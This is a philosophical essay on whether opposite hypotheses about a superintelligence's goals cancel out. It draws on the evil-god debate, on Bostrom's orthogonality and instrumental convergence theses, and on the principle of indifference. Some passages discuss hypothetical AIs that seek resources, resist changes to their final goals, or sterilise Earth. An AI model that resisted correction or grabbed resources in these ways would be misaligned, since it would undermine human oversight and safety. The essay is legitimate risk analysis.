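# Can we reason about what a superintelligence would want, or do opposite hypotheses cancel?

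## What does it mean for opposite hypotheses about a superintelligence to cancel?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Whether one would be dangerous depends largely on what it would want, and there is no example to examine. For any guess about its wants, someone can state the opposite and ask why the first guess is more probable. If nobody has a good answer, the two guesses seem to cancel.

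In July 2023 Elon Musk, who had just founded xAI, said that the safest AI would probably be a maximally curious one. He argued that a superintelligence would want people to stay around because "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). The blogger Scott Alexander replied that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing. Or it might study flourishing for a while and move on, like the experimenters who built colonies of contented rats and then went back to crueller experiments. Others expect disaster whatever the designers aim for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that smarter-than-human AI will bring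 an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. Musk repeated his argument in an interview with Walter Isaacson that aired on 20 October 2026, according to *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Someone who has listened to all this may conclude that nothing can be said, because one party has a story in which the AI keeps humanity, the other has a story in which it doesn't, and neither can show that its story is likelier. On the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* addresses a common related doubt, that a superintelligence would be too clever to predict. It points out that a weaker player cannot predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can easily predict that it will win. This is a good reply to that doubt, but it does not help the listener, who is unsure what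 the AI would want. We can predict that Stockfish will win only because we know it plays to win. Anyone who thought it equally likely that the program was trying to get itself checkmated could not predict the winner.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and Bostrom's two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. In Musk's proposal, understanding the universe is the AI's final goal and keeping humanity is an instrumental one, because there are things to learn from people. Alexander, in his points about fruit flies and rats, assumes the AI has that final goal but denies that it leads to the instrumental one. He also argues, at similar length, that nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI that final goal.

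Later in the same essay, Alexander states a mirror hypothesis, which reverses the value or aim in another hypothesis. Musk had worried that an AI taught one trait could easily flip to the opposite trait. Alexander answered that, if so, a curious AI could also flip, coming to prefer dull moon rocks and sterilising the Earth to get rid of its interesting cities. He didn't think this was probable, because he saw little evidence that such flips happen.

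Two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom frame most discussion of what a superintelligence might want. One is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore want only to calculate the decimals of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and he leaves open whether a fully *rational* agent would also have to grasp moral truths. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not how probable each is, and Bostrom himself thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values.

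Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that achieving them would make an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, whichever of many final goals it has and in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means to their goals. His candidates are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to drivers who have many different destinations but nearly all stop for fuel.

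Bostrom infers what agents are likely to pursue from what would be useful for them to have. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes the two with an example. A billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because getting it would take more effort than the money is worth to him.

### Credences, evidence and expected value

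A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the credence someone holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if another is true, and it measures which hypothesis the evidence favors and how strongly. The expected value of an action is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up.

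Suppose a laboratory has built a superintelligence but not yet switched it on. The staff know that its final goal is either to preserve humanity or to destroy it, and they assign each a prior of 0.5. An engineer then finds a page of old design notes. The probability of finding such a page is 0.6 if the machine is a preserver and 0.2 if it is a destroyer, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds move from 1:1 to 3:1, which makes the new credences 0.75 for preserver and 0.25 for destroyer. If the page had been equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio would have been 1 and the odds would have stayed even.

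Now suppose that switching the machine on is worth +100 if it is a preserver and −100 if it is a destroyer, and that leaving it off is worth 0. Before the engineer's find, the expected value of switching it on is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. Afterwards it is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50. Even credences balanced the reasons for and against only because the gain and the loss were the same size. If the loss is 300, even credences give 50 − 150 = −100, a clear reason to leave the machine off. With credences of 0.75 and 0.25, the expected value is 75 − 75 = 0, the same as leaving it off, although the staff now think a preserver three times as likely as a destroyer.

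### Three things that might cancel

When people say that two opposite guesses about a superintelligence cancel, they could mean any of the following:

- Their credences in the opposite goals are equal.
- Their predictions of what the agent will do balance, so that they expect some piece of behaviour no more than its contrary.
- Their own reasons for acting balance, so that no option has a higher expected value than another.

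The laboratory example shows that credences can cancel when reasons for acting do not, and vice versa. Predictions and credences need not cancel together either, and the usual illustration of this uses paperclips.

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. A paperclip minimiser wants as few as possible. Suppose an observer knows that a new superintelligence is one or the other and has a credence of 0.5 in each. The observer has no basis for predicting whether the world will have more or fewer paperclips in a century, because the two equally likely goals favour opposite outcomes.

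A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser would both have uses for metal, energy and computing power, even though their goals are opposite. The maximiser would use them to make paperclips, while the minimiser would use them to find and melt down every existing paperclip, close the factories, and keep watch so that nobody ever made another. The minimiser might never finish. Bostrom points out that even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had really made them, provided that checking didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. A minimiser could likewise keep searching for a paperclip it had missed.

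The arithmetic is short. Write *p* for the credence that the AI is a maximiser. The probability that it seeks resources is then

*p* × (probability that a maximiser seeks them) + (1 − *p*) × (probability that a minimiser seeks them).

If both of the probabilities in brackets are, say, 0.9, the total is 0.9 whatever the value of *p*, so the observer's ignorance about the goal doesn't affect the result. The prediction depends on the claim that both agents would seek resources. That claim has to be defended separately, because showing that the agents would find resources useful doesn't show that they would pursue them.

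Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same pair to explain why an agent would guard its goals. Turning a powerful maximiser into a minimiser would probably mean fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has reason to prevent the change. The minimiser has the matching reason to avoid becoming a maximiser. An observer can expect resistance to any such tampering without knowing which goal the AI would be defending. (The chess program that might be playing to lose is similar: it would still search many moves ahead.)

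The two opposite paperclip goals share means because both take a lot of work in the physical world. Other opposite goals share fewer means. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to end its own existence and who can readily do so. If the opposite hypothesis is an agent whose only goal is to exist for as long as possible, a prediction about survival cancels as completely as the prediction about the number of paperclips did. So whether predictions cancel depends on which goals are paired and which behaviour is being predicted. It is harder to say how often agents share means when nothing is known about their goals, and both Gallow and Tarsney offer proofs on this question.

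### The symmetry objection in numbered steps

The listener who concluded that nothing can be said needs cancellation at all three levels. The symmetry objection is the claim that a hypothesis has no more support than its mirror, so that neither can guide belief or action. Written out for the goals of a superintelligence, it runs:

1. For every hypothesis about a superintelligence's final goal there is a mirror hypothesis. (The mirror premise.)
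2. The mirror hypothesis is as probable as the original. (The equal-probability premise.)
3. If two opposite hypotheses are equally probable, neither supports any prediction of what the superintelligence will do.
4. If two opposite hypotheses are equally probable, they give no one a reason to act one way rather than another.
5. Therefore no hypothesis about a superintelligence's final goal can guide prediction or action.

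The layout is adapted from Page and Baker-Hytch's *Meeting the evil god challenge*. The challenge is to explain why it is more reasonable to believe in an all-good god than an all-evil one. Page and Baker-Hytch set it out in similar steps, and they also distinguish the claim that two hypotheses are symmetrical from the claim that they are equally probable.

The mirror premise is easy to accept for paperclips. The orthogonality thesis lends it some support, because if almost any final goal can accompany high intelligence, then a goal's opposite usually can too. But some goals have no obvious opposite. The opposite of an AI that wants to count the sand on Boracay might be one that wants the sand to stay uncounted, one that wants to wash it all into the sea, or one that wants to count it wrongly. Since such a goal has several possible opposites, hypotheses about it don't cancel in pairs.

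Even when a hypothesis has a clear opposite, the two may not be equally probable. Being able to state a hypothesis is no evidence for it, as Alexander's lover of moon rocks shows. To reject the equal-probability premise for a given pair, someone has to find a reason to believe one hypothesis that doesn't support its opposite equally well. Bostrom suggests two possible reasons. If designers know how to give an AI the goal they choose, that goal is far more probable than its opposite, and an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives. Alexander doubts that designers have the necessary control, because an AI rewarded for acting curious may pick up some other goal that happened to earn the same rewards. But his examples are strange goals related to curiosity, such as a wish to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to satisfy if the solar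 system were empty. Such failures are alarming, but they give no particular reason to expect the exact opposite of what the designers wanted.

It is hard to see any asymmetry between the two paperclip goals, since they are equally simple and no designer has a motive to build either. Someone can accept the equal-probability premise for this pair and still resist the conclusion, because steps 3 and 4 are false as general rules. The maximiser and the minimiser both want metal, and the laboratory facing a loss of 300 should leave its machine off at even odds. A defender of the objection can turn to narrower questions, where the two goals do call for opposite behaviour and the stakes on each side are equal. Whether a superintelligence would care about people for their own sake seems to be a question on which opposite goals call for opposite behaviour, and there a prediction does depend on whether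 one answer is more probable than the other.

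## Why believe in a good god rather than an evil one?

Philosophers of religion have argued for more than fifty years about the hypothesis that an all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good god made the world, and the opposite hypothesis that its maker was just as powerful and knowing but all-evil. Hardly anyone believes in the evil god, but philosophers discuss it to find out whether people have any better reasons to believe in the good one.

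The problem of evil is that an all-good god would want to prevent suffering and wickedness, and an all-powerful god could do so, yet the world is full of both. A theodicy is an explanation of why a good god would allow them. Belief in an evil god faces the problem of good, which is that an all-powerful evil god would want to prevent happiness and kindness and could do so, yet there is plenty of both. A reverse theodicy is an explanation of why an evil god would allow them.

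### From Madden and Hare to Law

The philosopher Stephen Law gave the evil-god challenge its name and its best-known form. Law (2010) observes in *The evil-god challenge* that theists usually dismiss the evil god out of hand because they think the world contains too much good for such a being to have made it. He asks why they don't dismiss the good god because of all the evil.

The idea is older than the name. Edward Madden and Peter Hare wrote in 1968 that the problems of good and evil were "completely isomorphic", meaning that each argument in one debate has an exact counterpart in the other. Steven Cahn took a similar view in the 1970s, as did Edward Stein and Christopher New in the 1990s. Many of these writers seem not to have known of each other's articles, as Collins (2018) notes in *The evil-god challenge*, which shares its main title with Law's paper. Law learned only after a journal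 had accepted his paper that Peter Millican had made much the same argument in 1989.

Law claims less than Madden and Hare did. In an interview with the philosopher Jack Symes in *Philosophers on God*, Law (2024) says the two hypotheses are only roughly symmetrical, so he asks for a *significant* difference between them. Someone may have slightly better reason to believe in fairies at the bottom of the garden than in Santa Claus, he says, but both beliefs are absurd.

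Lancaster-Thomas (2020), in *An Exploration of the Evil-god Challenge*, separates weak and strong forms of the challenge. In the weak form, which New considered, both hypotheses are coherent and well supported, and nobody has reasonable grounds for choosing between them. In the strong form, which Madden and Hare, Cahn, and Law defended, the evil god is absurd, so the good god must be too. The weak form closely resembles the symmetry objection to claims about a superintelligence. The strong form needs the extra premise that the evil god is absurd, and much of the argument has been about that premise.

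### Free will, forwards and backwards

The free-will theodicy is among the most popular, and Law's reversal of it shows how the method works. The table compares the two.

| | Why a good god allows evil | Why an evil god allows good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the god wants | Good acts for which people deserve credit | Evil acts for which people deserve blame |
| Why puppets won't do | Puppets that always behaved well would deserve no credit | Puppets that always behaved badly would deserve no blame |
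| What the god does | Gives people free will | Gives people free will |
| What it costs | Some people choose murder and torture | Some people choose kindness and generosity |
| Why the god accepts the cost | Freely chosen virtue matters more | Freely chosen wickedness matters more |

Law expects most readers to find the right-hand column ridiculous. He then asks them what makes the left-hand column any better.

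Law treats other theodicies in the same way. Some theists think suffering builds character, much as a child has to graze their knees to learn to ride a bicycle. Law replies that an evil god would give us healthy young bodies in order to take them away, and children to love because only people who love their children are tormented when the children die.

Some theodicies don't reverse so neatly. Augustine thought that evil came into the world when Adam and Eve sinned, and Law admits that this has no obvious counterpart. He doesn't think this weakens his argument much, since there was no Adam or Eve, and animals suffered for millions of years before there were any people to sin. Other theodicies may work better in reverse. Perhaps a good god lets people like Job suffer to test their faith. Collins replies that an evil god would have a stronger motive to set such a test. Irrational belief is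 bad, so an evil god might want people to worship it irrationally, and all the good in the world serves that aim by making it irrational to believe in an evil god.

### The argument in five steps

Page and Baker-Hytch restate the challenge in terms of probability. Here GG is the hypothesis that there is a good god, EG is the hypothesis that there is an evil god, and Pr(GG|E) is the probability of GG given all the evidence E. The symbol ≈ means "is roughly equal to".

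1. GG and EG are roughly symmetrical in how well reason and evidence support them.
2. If two hypotheses are roughly symmetrical in this way, they are roughly equally probable given E.
3. Therefore Pr(GG|E) ≈ Pr(EG|E).
4. Pr(EG|E) is very low.
5. Therefore Pr(GG|E) is very low.

Step 4 is the extra premise of the strong form. Unlike the preserver and the destroyer in the laboratory example, the two gods don't exhaust the possibilities, as Collins points out. There may be no god, many gods, or one that is neither supremely good nor supremely evil. Steps 1 to 3 are therefore compatible with each god having a probability of 0.4 or of one in a million, and only step 4 makes the probability low.

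Most of the literature is about step 1, which Page and Baker-Hytch divide into three symmetries:

- *Intrinsic symmetry*: the idea of an all-evil god is about as coherent and plausible in itself as the idea of an all-good one.
- *Natural theology symmetry*: the evidence that people offer for a god, such as consciousness or the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, supports both hypotheses about equally.
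- *Theodicy symmetry*: most of the important theodicies have reverse versions that are about as plausible.

Page and Baker-Hytch think the challenge fails if even one of these breaks down. That seems too quick, because Step 3 is about the total support for each god, and an advantage for the good god under one heading could offset a disadvantage under another. The size of each asymmetry therefore matters as well as its existence.

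### Is an evil god even possible?

Augustine held that a wound or a disease is only an absence of health. When the body heals, the wound stops existing rather than moving somewhere else. On this *privation view*, evil is always the lack of some good that ought to be there. A wholly evil being that owed its existence to nothing else would then be incoherent, because evil can exist only as a defect in something good.

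Law first responded in a blog comment, reproduced on the website Strange Notions, where he called the privation view wrong and asked why we shouldn't flip it and say that good is the privation. Collins works out the reversed argument in detail. When a healthy body falls ill, its health doesn't move somewhere else either, so the same reasoning would show that health is only an absence of disease. Collins calls Augustine's argument a poor one, and the reversed version is no worse. He also quotes Schopenhauer, who sincerely believed something close to the reversed view. Schopenhauer observed that we notice the small place where the shoe pinches and never the health of the rest of the body, and concluded that pain is something positive and happiness merely its absence.

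Page and Baker-Hytch reply that Collins has reversed some of the weaker arguments for the privation view. They think the strongest argument starts from how people use the words "good" and "bad". Good cakes, good cars and good assassins have no property in common. "Good" means meeting the standards for a thing's kind and "bad" means falling short of them, so badness is a kind of lack. A defender of the evil god can't simply swap the two words, because nobody calls a car good for failing to do what cars are for. Goodness can be described as the absence of defects, but Page and Baker-Hytch compare this to describing left-handed writing as writing with the end of a limb that is neither the right hand nor a foot.

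This does look like an asymmetry, since the argument from usage has no obvious reversal, but it is less clear that it rules out an evil god. Collins remarks that even if the concept of good comes before the concept of evil, evil itself need not depend on good. It is also unclear what standards would apply to a god that nobody made. If none do, the god can be neither good by meeting them nor bad by falling short of them. In *The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge*, Collins (2024) returns to whether the best arguments for the privation view have equally plausible parodies.

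Page and Baker-Hytch argue that if a theory about goodness excludes an evil god and has probability *n*, then the probability of an evil god is at most 1 − *n*. They don't claim to have proved that an evil god is impossible. Besides the privation view, they name several other theories that would exclude an evil god. On one, whatever god wills is good, so no god could be evil, however cruel its will might seem to us. On another, god's own character is the standard of goodness, so again no god could be evil. They think an evil god is clearly compatible only with the view that moral truths are independent of god, and that the theories excluding it are together quite probable.

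The size of the good god's advantage depends on *n*. Suppose the two gods would be equally probable if all these theories were false, and the good god is equally probable whether or not any of them is true. Then the good god is 1/(1 − *n*) times as probable as the evil one. If *n* is 0.5, the good god is twice as probable, and Law could compare this to the difference between fairies and Santa Claus. For the good god to be ten times as probable, *n* has to be 0.9.

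### Would knowing the good be a reason to do it?

Some philosophers hold that nobody can want something without seeing it as good. If they are right, an all-knowing god would never want evil, because it would never mistake evil for good. Collins considers arguments of this kind the strongest objections to symmetry and discusses two versions.

Peter Forrest argues that judging an action to be best is enough to move an agent to do it, unless the agent suffers from weakness of will. His evidence is that when we knowingly do wrong, we feel temptation pulling us toward the act and our moral judgement pulling us away from it. If judging an act to be wrong directly attracted us to it, both would pull us toward it. Collins replies that this is evidence about ordinary people and may not apply to a god, especially since Forrest thinks that God, unlike us, has no desires or character.

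Christopher Weaver instead starts from the premise that having a moral duty means having a reason to act on it. A being that knew all its duties would then know it had reasons to fulfil them. Weaver adds that anyone with a good reason to do something could possibly be moved to do it. It would follow that a god cannot be evil by nature, because such a god could never be moved by its duties. Collins answers with a mirror-image premise, which he calls *immoral rationalism*, that knowing an act is wrong is itself a reason to do it. He admits that this begs the question, and asks whether Weaver's premise begs it any less.

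I think Weaver's premise does better here, because he defends it on the grounds that it fits Kant's ethics, which Collins acknowledges as a leading theory. Collins names no comparable theory that fits immoral rationalism. He also replies that an evil god need not be evil by nature, and might even be worse if it could have been good. He concedes that Forrest and Weaver may have found an asymmetry in favour of the good god, but he calls it modest and thinks other asymmetries offset it.

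### Which arguments for a creator bear on its character?

Natural theology argues for a god from reason and observation of the world. Law thinks most of its popular arguments don't help us choose between a good god and an evil one. At best they support a first cause, a necessary being or an intelligent designer, without indicating its moral character. If he's right, the evidence in these arguments is equally likely under either god, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

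Page and Baker-Hytch argue that fine-tuning and consciousness can also be evidence about what a god wants. Such evidence supports a god only if a god would be fairly likely to create life and conscious beings, and how likely that is depends on what the god wants. In their example, either Derek or Laura has cooked dinner, and at first you think each equally likely. Then you find that the dish contains meat that took a lot of preparation, and you know that Laura hates preparing meat. The meat is evidence that there was a cook, and also that the cook was Derek.

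They argue that a good god would very probably create conscious beings, because most worlds good enough to create contain them and because a loving god would want someone to love. They are less sure that an evil god would, because a being consumed by hatred might hate even itself, and might prefer to wallow alone and create nothing.

Page and Baker-Hytch give no figures, but if, for illustration, the probability of creating conscious beings is 0.9 for the good god and 0.6 for the evil one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and even odds become 3 to 2 in favor of the good god. The evil god's probability would have to be much lower to make a large difference, and they allow that an evil god might well create people in order to harm them. They also consider an evil god who creates people in order to hate them, but reply that hating someone includes wanting distance from them, and the surest way to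 get it is never to create them. But on the same definition, hating someone also includes wanting what is bad for them, and nothing can be bad for people who never exist.

A few arguments do lead specifically to a good god. The ontological argument is that the greatest conceivable being must exist, since it would be less great if it didn't. Law offers a reversed version, in which a maximally evil being must exist because it would be less evil if it were imaginary. Page and Baker-Hytch answer that recent defenders of the argument have given specific reasons why parodies of their versions fail, and that supporters of the challenge have hardly engaged with those reasons. Law also objects that few philosophers, even among theists, find any ontological argument convincing.

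The ontological argument's unpopularity is a weak defence here. A valid argument's conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together. So someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the premises of a valid ontological argument are all true must give the good god a probability of at least 5 per cent, which is much more than Law would allow the evil god. To keep the symmetry, he needs to show either that the premises are almost certainly not all true or that a reversed argument has premises about as probable.

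Law thinks religious experience is evidence that favours the evil god. People in different traditions report miracles and revelations that contradict each other. A good god would surely not mislead people like that, but an evil god might pose as a good one to each group, perform real miracles for all of them, and enjoy the wars that followed.

*Who Knows!* (Fernández Gel, 2025) argues for another asymmetry, which is that the evil-god hypothesis casts serious doubt on our ability to know things, while the good-god hypothesis casts less. Collins had earlier answered a related objection by arguing that an evil god need not care only about deception. He wrote that people have to see the world fairly accurately to hurt each other effectively, and that a brain in a vat can neither help nor harm anyone.

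### Torture world and bliss world

Many theists think it obvious that the world holds much more good than evil. If so, the good is stronger evidence against an evil god than the evil is against a good one. Law doubts that anyone can weigh the two, and points out that for most of human history only slightly more than half of children survived to adulthood. He also thinks the balance matters less than it seems to, because the evidence could rule out both gods even if it were stronger against one, just as we could have enough evidence to rule out both Santa Claus and fairies even if we had ten times as much against Santa Claus.

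Page and Baker-Hytch also attack the free-will pair directly. They imagine a *torture world*, where people have no free will and spend their whole lives in torment, each facing a screen that shows family members being tortured. They compare it with a *mixed world* like ours, where people have free will and things sometimes go well and sometimes badly. Everyone they asked would rather live in the mixed world. They conclude that a god who wanted to maximise evil would have chosen the torture world and thought free will a mistake.

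The reverse of the torture world is a *bliss world*, where people have no free will and feel nothing but pleasure. Page and Baker-Hytch think many of us would turn it down for a life in which our choices made a difference, or would at least find the decision hard. So a good god has no strong reason to prefer the bliss world, while an evil god has a strong reason to prefer the torture world. Our living in a mixed world is therefore stronger evidence against the evil god than against the good one.

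The comparison depends on what an evil god wants. People's preference for one world over another shows which is worse *for* them, which isn't the same as which contains more wickedness. Collins cites the writer Primo Levi, who thought the Nazis' most demonic crime was creating squads of prisoners who had to carry out monstrous orders, because this shifted some of the guilt onto the victims. An evil god that wanted people to be guilty would have a reason to give them free will. Page and Baker-Hytch concede in a note that the mixed world may contain more evil overall, but they still expect an evil god to prefer the world its creatures would like least.

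"All-good" has several possible opposites, as does the goal of counting the sand on Boracay. One is a god that wants as much pain as possible, and another is a god that wants as much guilt as possible. The torture world is a good argument against the pain-seeking god but a poor one against the guilt-seeking god. Collins admits that defenders of an evil god tend to pick whichever aim suits their current argument. He adds that theists do this too, saying at different times that their god wants people to be virtuous, to have faith, or to get what they deserve.

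Page and Baker-Hytch also say that they don't find reverse theodicies absurd. They describe someone who has strong evidence that some god exists but doesn't know whether it is good or evil. Such a person would look for an explanation of the world's unexpected evil, or its unexpected good. A person who already thought that there was no god would see no need for one. If this is right, whether someone finds a reverse theodicy absurd depends partly on how probable they thought a god was beforehand. This is a reply to step 4, but it doesn't show that the god is good.

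### Does the challenge survive if an evil god is impossible?

Law thinks his challenge to theists would stand even if an evil god were proved impossible. He asks them to set the proof aside and consider how reasonable it would otherwise be to believe in an evil god. If they would still reject one because of all the good in the world, they have to explain why the evil in the world doesn't count as heavily against a good god. Page and Baker-Hytch call this the *bracketing move*. If it works, Law doesn't need intrinsic symmetry.

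The move depends on the premise that the good in the world is enough, by itself, to make an evil god extremely improbable. Law thinks nearly everyone agrees with this. Page and Baker-Hytch informally asked around 60 theist philosophers, and only three said that the amount of goodness was their main reason for rejecting an evil god. Symes expresses a similar doubt in his comments on the interview with Law. According to The Panpsycast, a philosophy podcast, Symes thinks there are enough asymmetries to defeat the challenge. Law has said in reply to another critic, William Lane Craig, that he isn't describing how believers actually reason. He claims only that anyone *could* reasonably reject an evil god because of the good in the world. The survey doesn't refute that claim, but it makes it harder for Law to support it by appealing to what everybody finds obvious.

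Page and Baker-Hytch also accuse Law of relying selectively on theists' intuitions. Theists who think the world is too good to have been made by an evil god also tend to think it contains far more good than evil. Law relies heavily on the first judgement and gives almost no weight to the second.

A challenger could avoid relying on intuitions by giving the evil god a definite aim, such as inflicting the greatest possible pain on every creature at every moment. A single pleasant experience would refute that hypothesis. For the two hypotheses to be parallel, the good god would need the aim of giving every creature the greatest possible pleasure at every moment. Evil and pain refute that hypothesis just as easily, and Page and Baker-Hytch see no reason to think that the god of ordinary theism has such an aim.

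Law can still appeal to the comparison with Santa and the fairies, and say that the world contains more than enough evil to rule out a good god, whatever the exact balance. But that argument is the problem of evil, which doesn't depend on symmetry and would be just as strong or weak if nobody had ever thought of an evil god. Law partly accepts this limited role for his reverse theodicies. He says he is trying to make "the penny drop" for theists by letting them see their reasoning from the outside.

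### Hendricks and the rabbit in the garden

Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, grants the symmetry for the sake of argument and attacks step 4. He reconstructs Law's problem of good as follows. For some good things, we can't think of any reason why an evil god would allow them, so there is probably no such reason. An evil god wouldn't allow good things without a reason, so there is probably no evil god.

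Hendricks compares the search for such a reason to looking for a rabbit in a garden. Not finding one is good evidence that there isn't one if the garden is small and open and you see well, but very weak evidence if the garden is enormous, you can't get into parts of it and your eyesight is poor. Sceptical theists, whose position the philosopher John Danaher has compared with some warnings about AI, think that looking for a good god's reasons for allowing evil is like searching the enormous garden. Hendricks argues that we are equally badly placed to look for an evil god's reasons for allowing good. In that case the problem of good fails, and Law has no basis for saying that an evil god is absurd.

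Law agrees that sceptical theism helps both gods equally, but he thinks it is false. If a god may have reasons we can't imagine, it may have such reasons for deceiving us about the past, or about whether there is an orange on the table. Sceptical theists then could not justifiably trust memory or the senses. Hendricks replies with a story about the philosopher William Alston, who revealed near the end of an essay that he had chosen its title to deceive his readers. Those readers now know that authors sometimes have hidden reasons for misleading titles, but they can still reasonably expect a book called *The Fall and Hypertime* to be about the fall of humanity and hypertime.

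The comparison isn't very reassuring. Readers trust titles because they have opened many books and found that the titles fitted. If a god might be deceiving us about everything we remember and perceive, we can't use our past experience to check its honesty in the same way. (Hendricks has other replies, which depend on theories of knowledge that don't require people to make such checks.)

If Hendricks is right, neither god can be dismissed as absurd, but the weak form of the challenge remains, because sceptical theism gives nobody a reason to believe in the good god rather than the evil one. Hendricks responds in an appendix, where he drops the assumption of symmetry. He argues, for example, that theists who accept a version of the ontological argument have a reason for their belief that they don't think believers in an evil god have. Anastasia Scrutton has tried to break the tie by arguing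 that people are better off believing in a good god, but this benefit isn't evidence that a good god exists.

### Mirroring the reasons as well as the hypothesis

The mirror image of a view is easy to state. Law reversed the privation view in one sentence of a blog comment, and Collins produced immoral rationalism with only a definition. But to show that two opposite hypotheses are equally probable, someone has to construct a counterpart to each reason for the original and show that it is about as strong. If the original reason has independent support, as Weaver's premise has from Kant's ethics, the counterpart needs similar support of its own.

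The results then have to be combined. Collins expects the modest asymmetries in this debate to offset each other, and they might. A likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the good god and another of 2 in favour of the evil god would leave the odds unchanged. But if the two gods started out equally probable, three independent ratios of 2 in favour of the good god would make it eight times as probable as the evil one. We can't tell which case is closer to the truth just from the fact that every argument has some sort of reversal.

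Even a careful comparison may not settle the matter. Lancaster-Thomas concludes that where the parallel doesn't persuade theists, their case always ultimately rests on intuitions that believers in an evil god wouldn't share. People will build a superintelligence and can examine how they did it, which gives claims about it at least one advantage over claims about a god. Someone who answers an argument about its goals by stating the opposite goal still has to explain what about the way people build such machines supports that goal equally well.

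## Does not knowing an AI's goals make every goal equally likely?

Someone who answers a claim about an AI's goals by stating the opposite goal may argue that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. When we have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another, they may add, we should give both the same probability. This rule is called the *principle of indifference*. If it is sound, the symmetry objection needs no evidence for its premise that the opposite goals are equally likely.

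In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), the philosopher Michael Huemer explains why the rule is attractive. Suppose a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim. A person with no reason to prefer A to B can't have more reason to believe one than the other. If reasons come in amounts at all, the two amounts must then be equal.

### One question with several answers

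To use the principle, we need a list of possibilities, and the answer depends on the list even when our knowledge of the AI stays the same. Call an AI friendly if it wants people to do well for their own sake, hostile if it wants to harm them for its own sake, and indifferent if its final goal has nothing to do with people. An observer who lists only "friendly" and "hostile" gives friendliness a probability of 1/2. Adding "indifferent" to the list lowers it to 1/3. If the observer instead lists a million individual goals, such as counting the sand on Boracay, a hundred of which would make the AI friendly, the probability of friendliness is 1 in 10,000.

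Some lists of possibilities are worse than others. Huemer imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52, since there are 52 kinds of card. But someone could list the possibilities as a three, a four or something else, which gives a four 1/3, and then divide fours into clubs and non-clubs, which gives the four of clubs 1/6. Hardly anyone would take the second answer seriously, because "something else" groups together 44 cards. "Friendly" and "hostile" also seem to group together many different goals, which favours the person who counts goals individually.

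A pack has 52 cards because a manufacturer printed 52, but there is no such fixed list of possible goals. We can split the goal of counting the sand on Boracay into counting it by Tuesday, counting it by Wednesday, and so on. We can split the goal of helping people flourish just as finely, by varying how much weight it gives to health, friendship or freedom. To say that friendly goals are rare, we need a *measure*, a rule that assigns a size to each region of the space of goals. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has asked people who call the space of possible minds enormous how they measured it without being arbitrary.

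### Bertrand's chord

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle that shows the difficulty precisely. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius *r*, with its corners on the circle. If we draw a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle), how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- *Choose the two ends at random.* Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. The probability is 1/3.
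- *Choose the distance from the centre at random.* Pick a point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. Each side of the triangle lies *r*/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is closer than that. The probability is 1/2.
- *Choose the midpoint at random.* Every point inside the circle, except the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is longer than a side if its midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of radius *r*/2. The smaller circle has π(*r*/2)² ÷ π*r*² = 1/4 of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

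Each method treats some set of possibilities evenly, and nothing in the question gives a reason to prefer one set over the others. The question has a definite answer once we know how someone draws the chord. If they spin a pointer twice and join the two stopping points, they will get a long chord a third of the time. If they scatter darts evenly over the circle and centre a chord on each dart, they will get a long chord a quarter of the time. "A random goal" is an incomplete description in the same way, because it doesn't specify how the goal is picked.

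### Huemer's restriction

Huemer tries to save the principle of indifference by restricting where it applies. He thinks that when one set of possibilities explains another, we should assign equal probabilities to the possibilities in the explanatory set. In his example, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue and green ones, then makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The marble's colour explains the state of the lamp, so we should treat the three colours as equally likely. The probability that the lamp is on is then 1/3, rather than the 1/2 we would get by treating "on" and "off" as equally likely.

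The explanation need not be an earlier cause. Huemer also imagines an artificial brain that could be in any of four million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful and 50,000 pleasurable. He thinks the probability of pain is 100,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 2.5 per cent, because the physical state determines whether the brain is in pain. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely would instead give pain a probability of 1/3.

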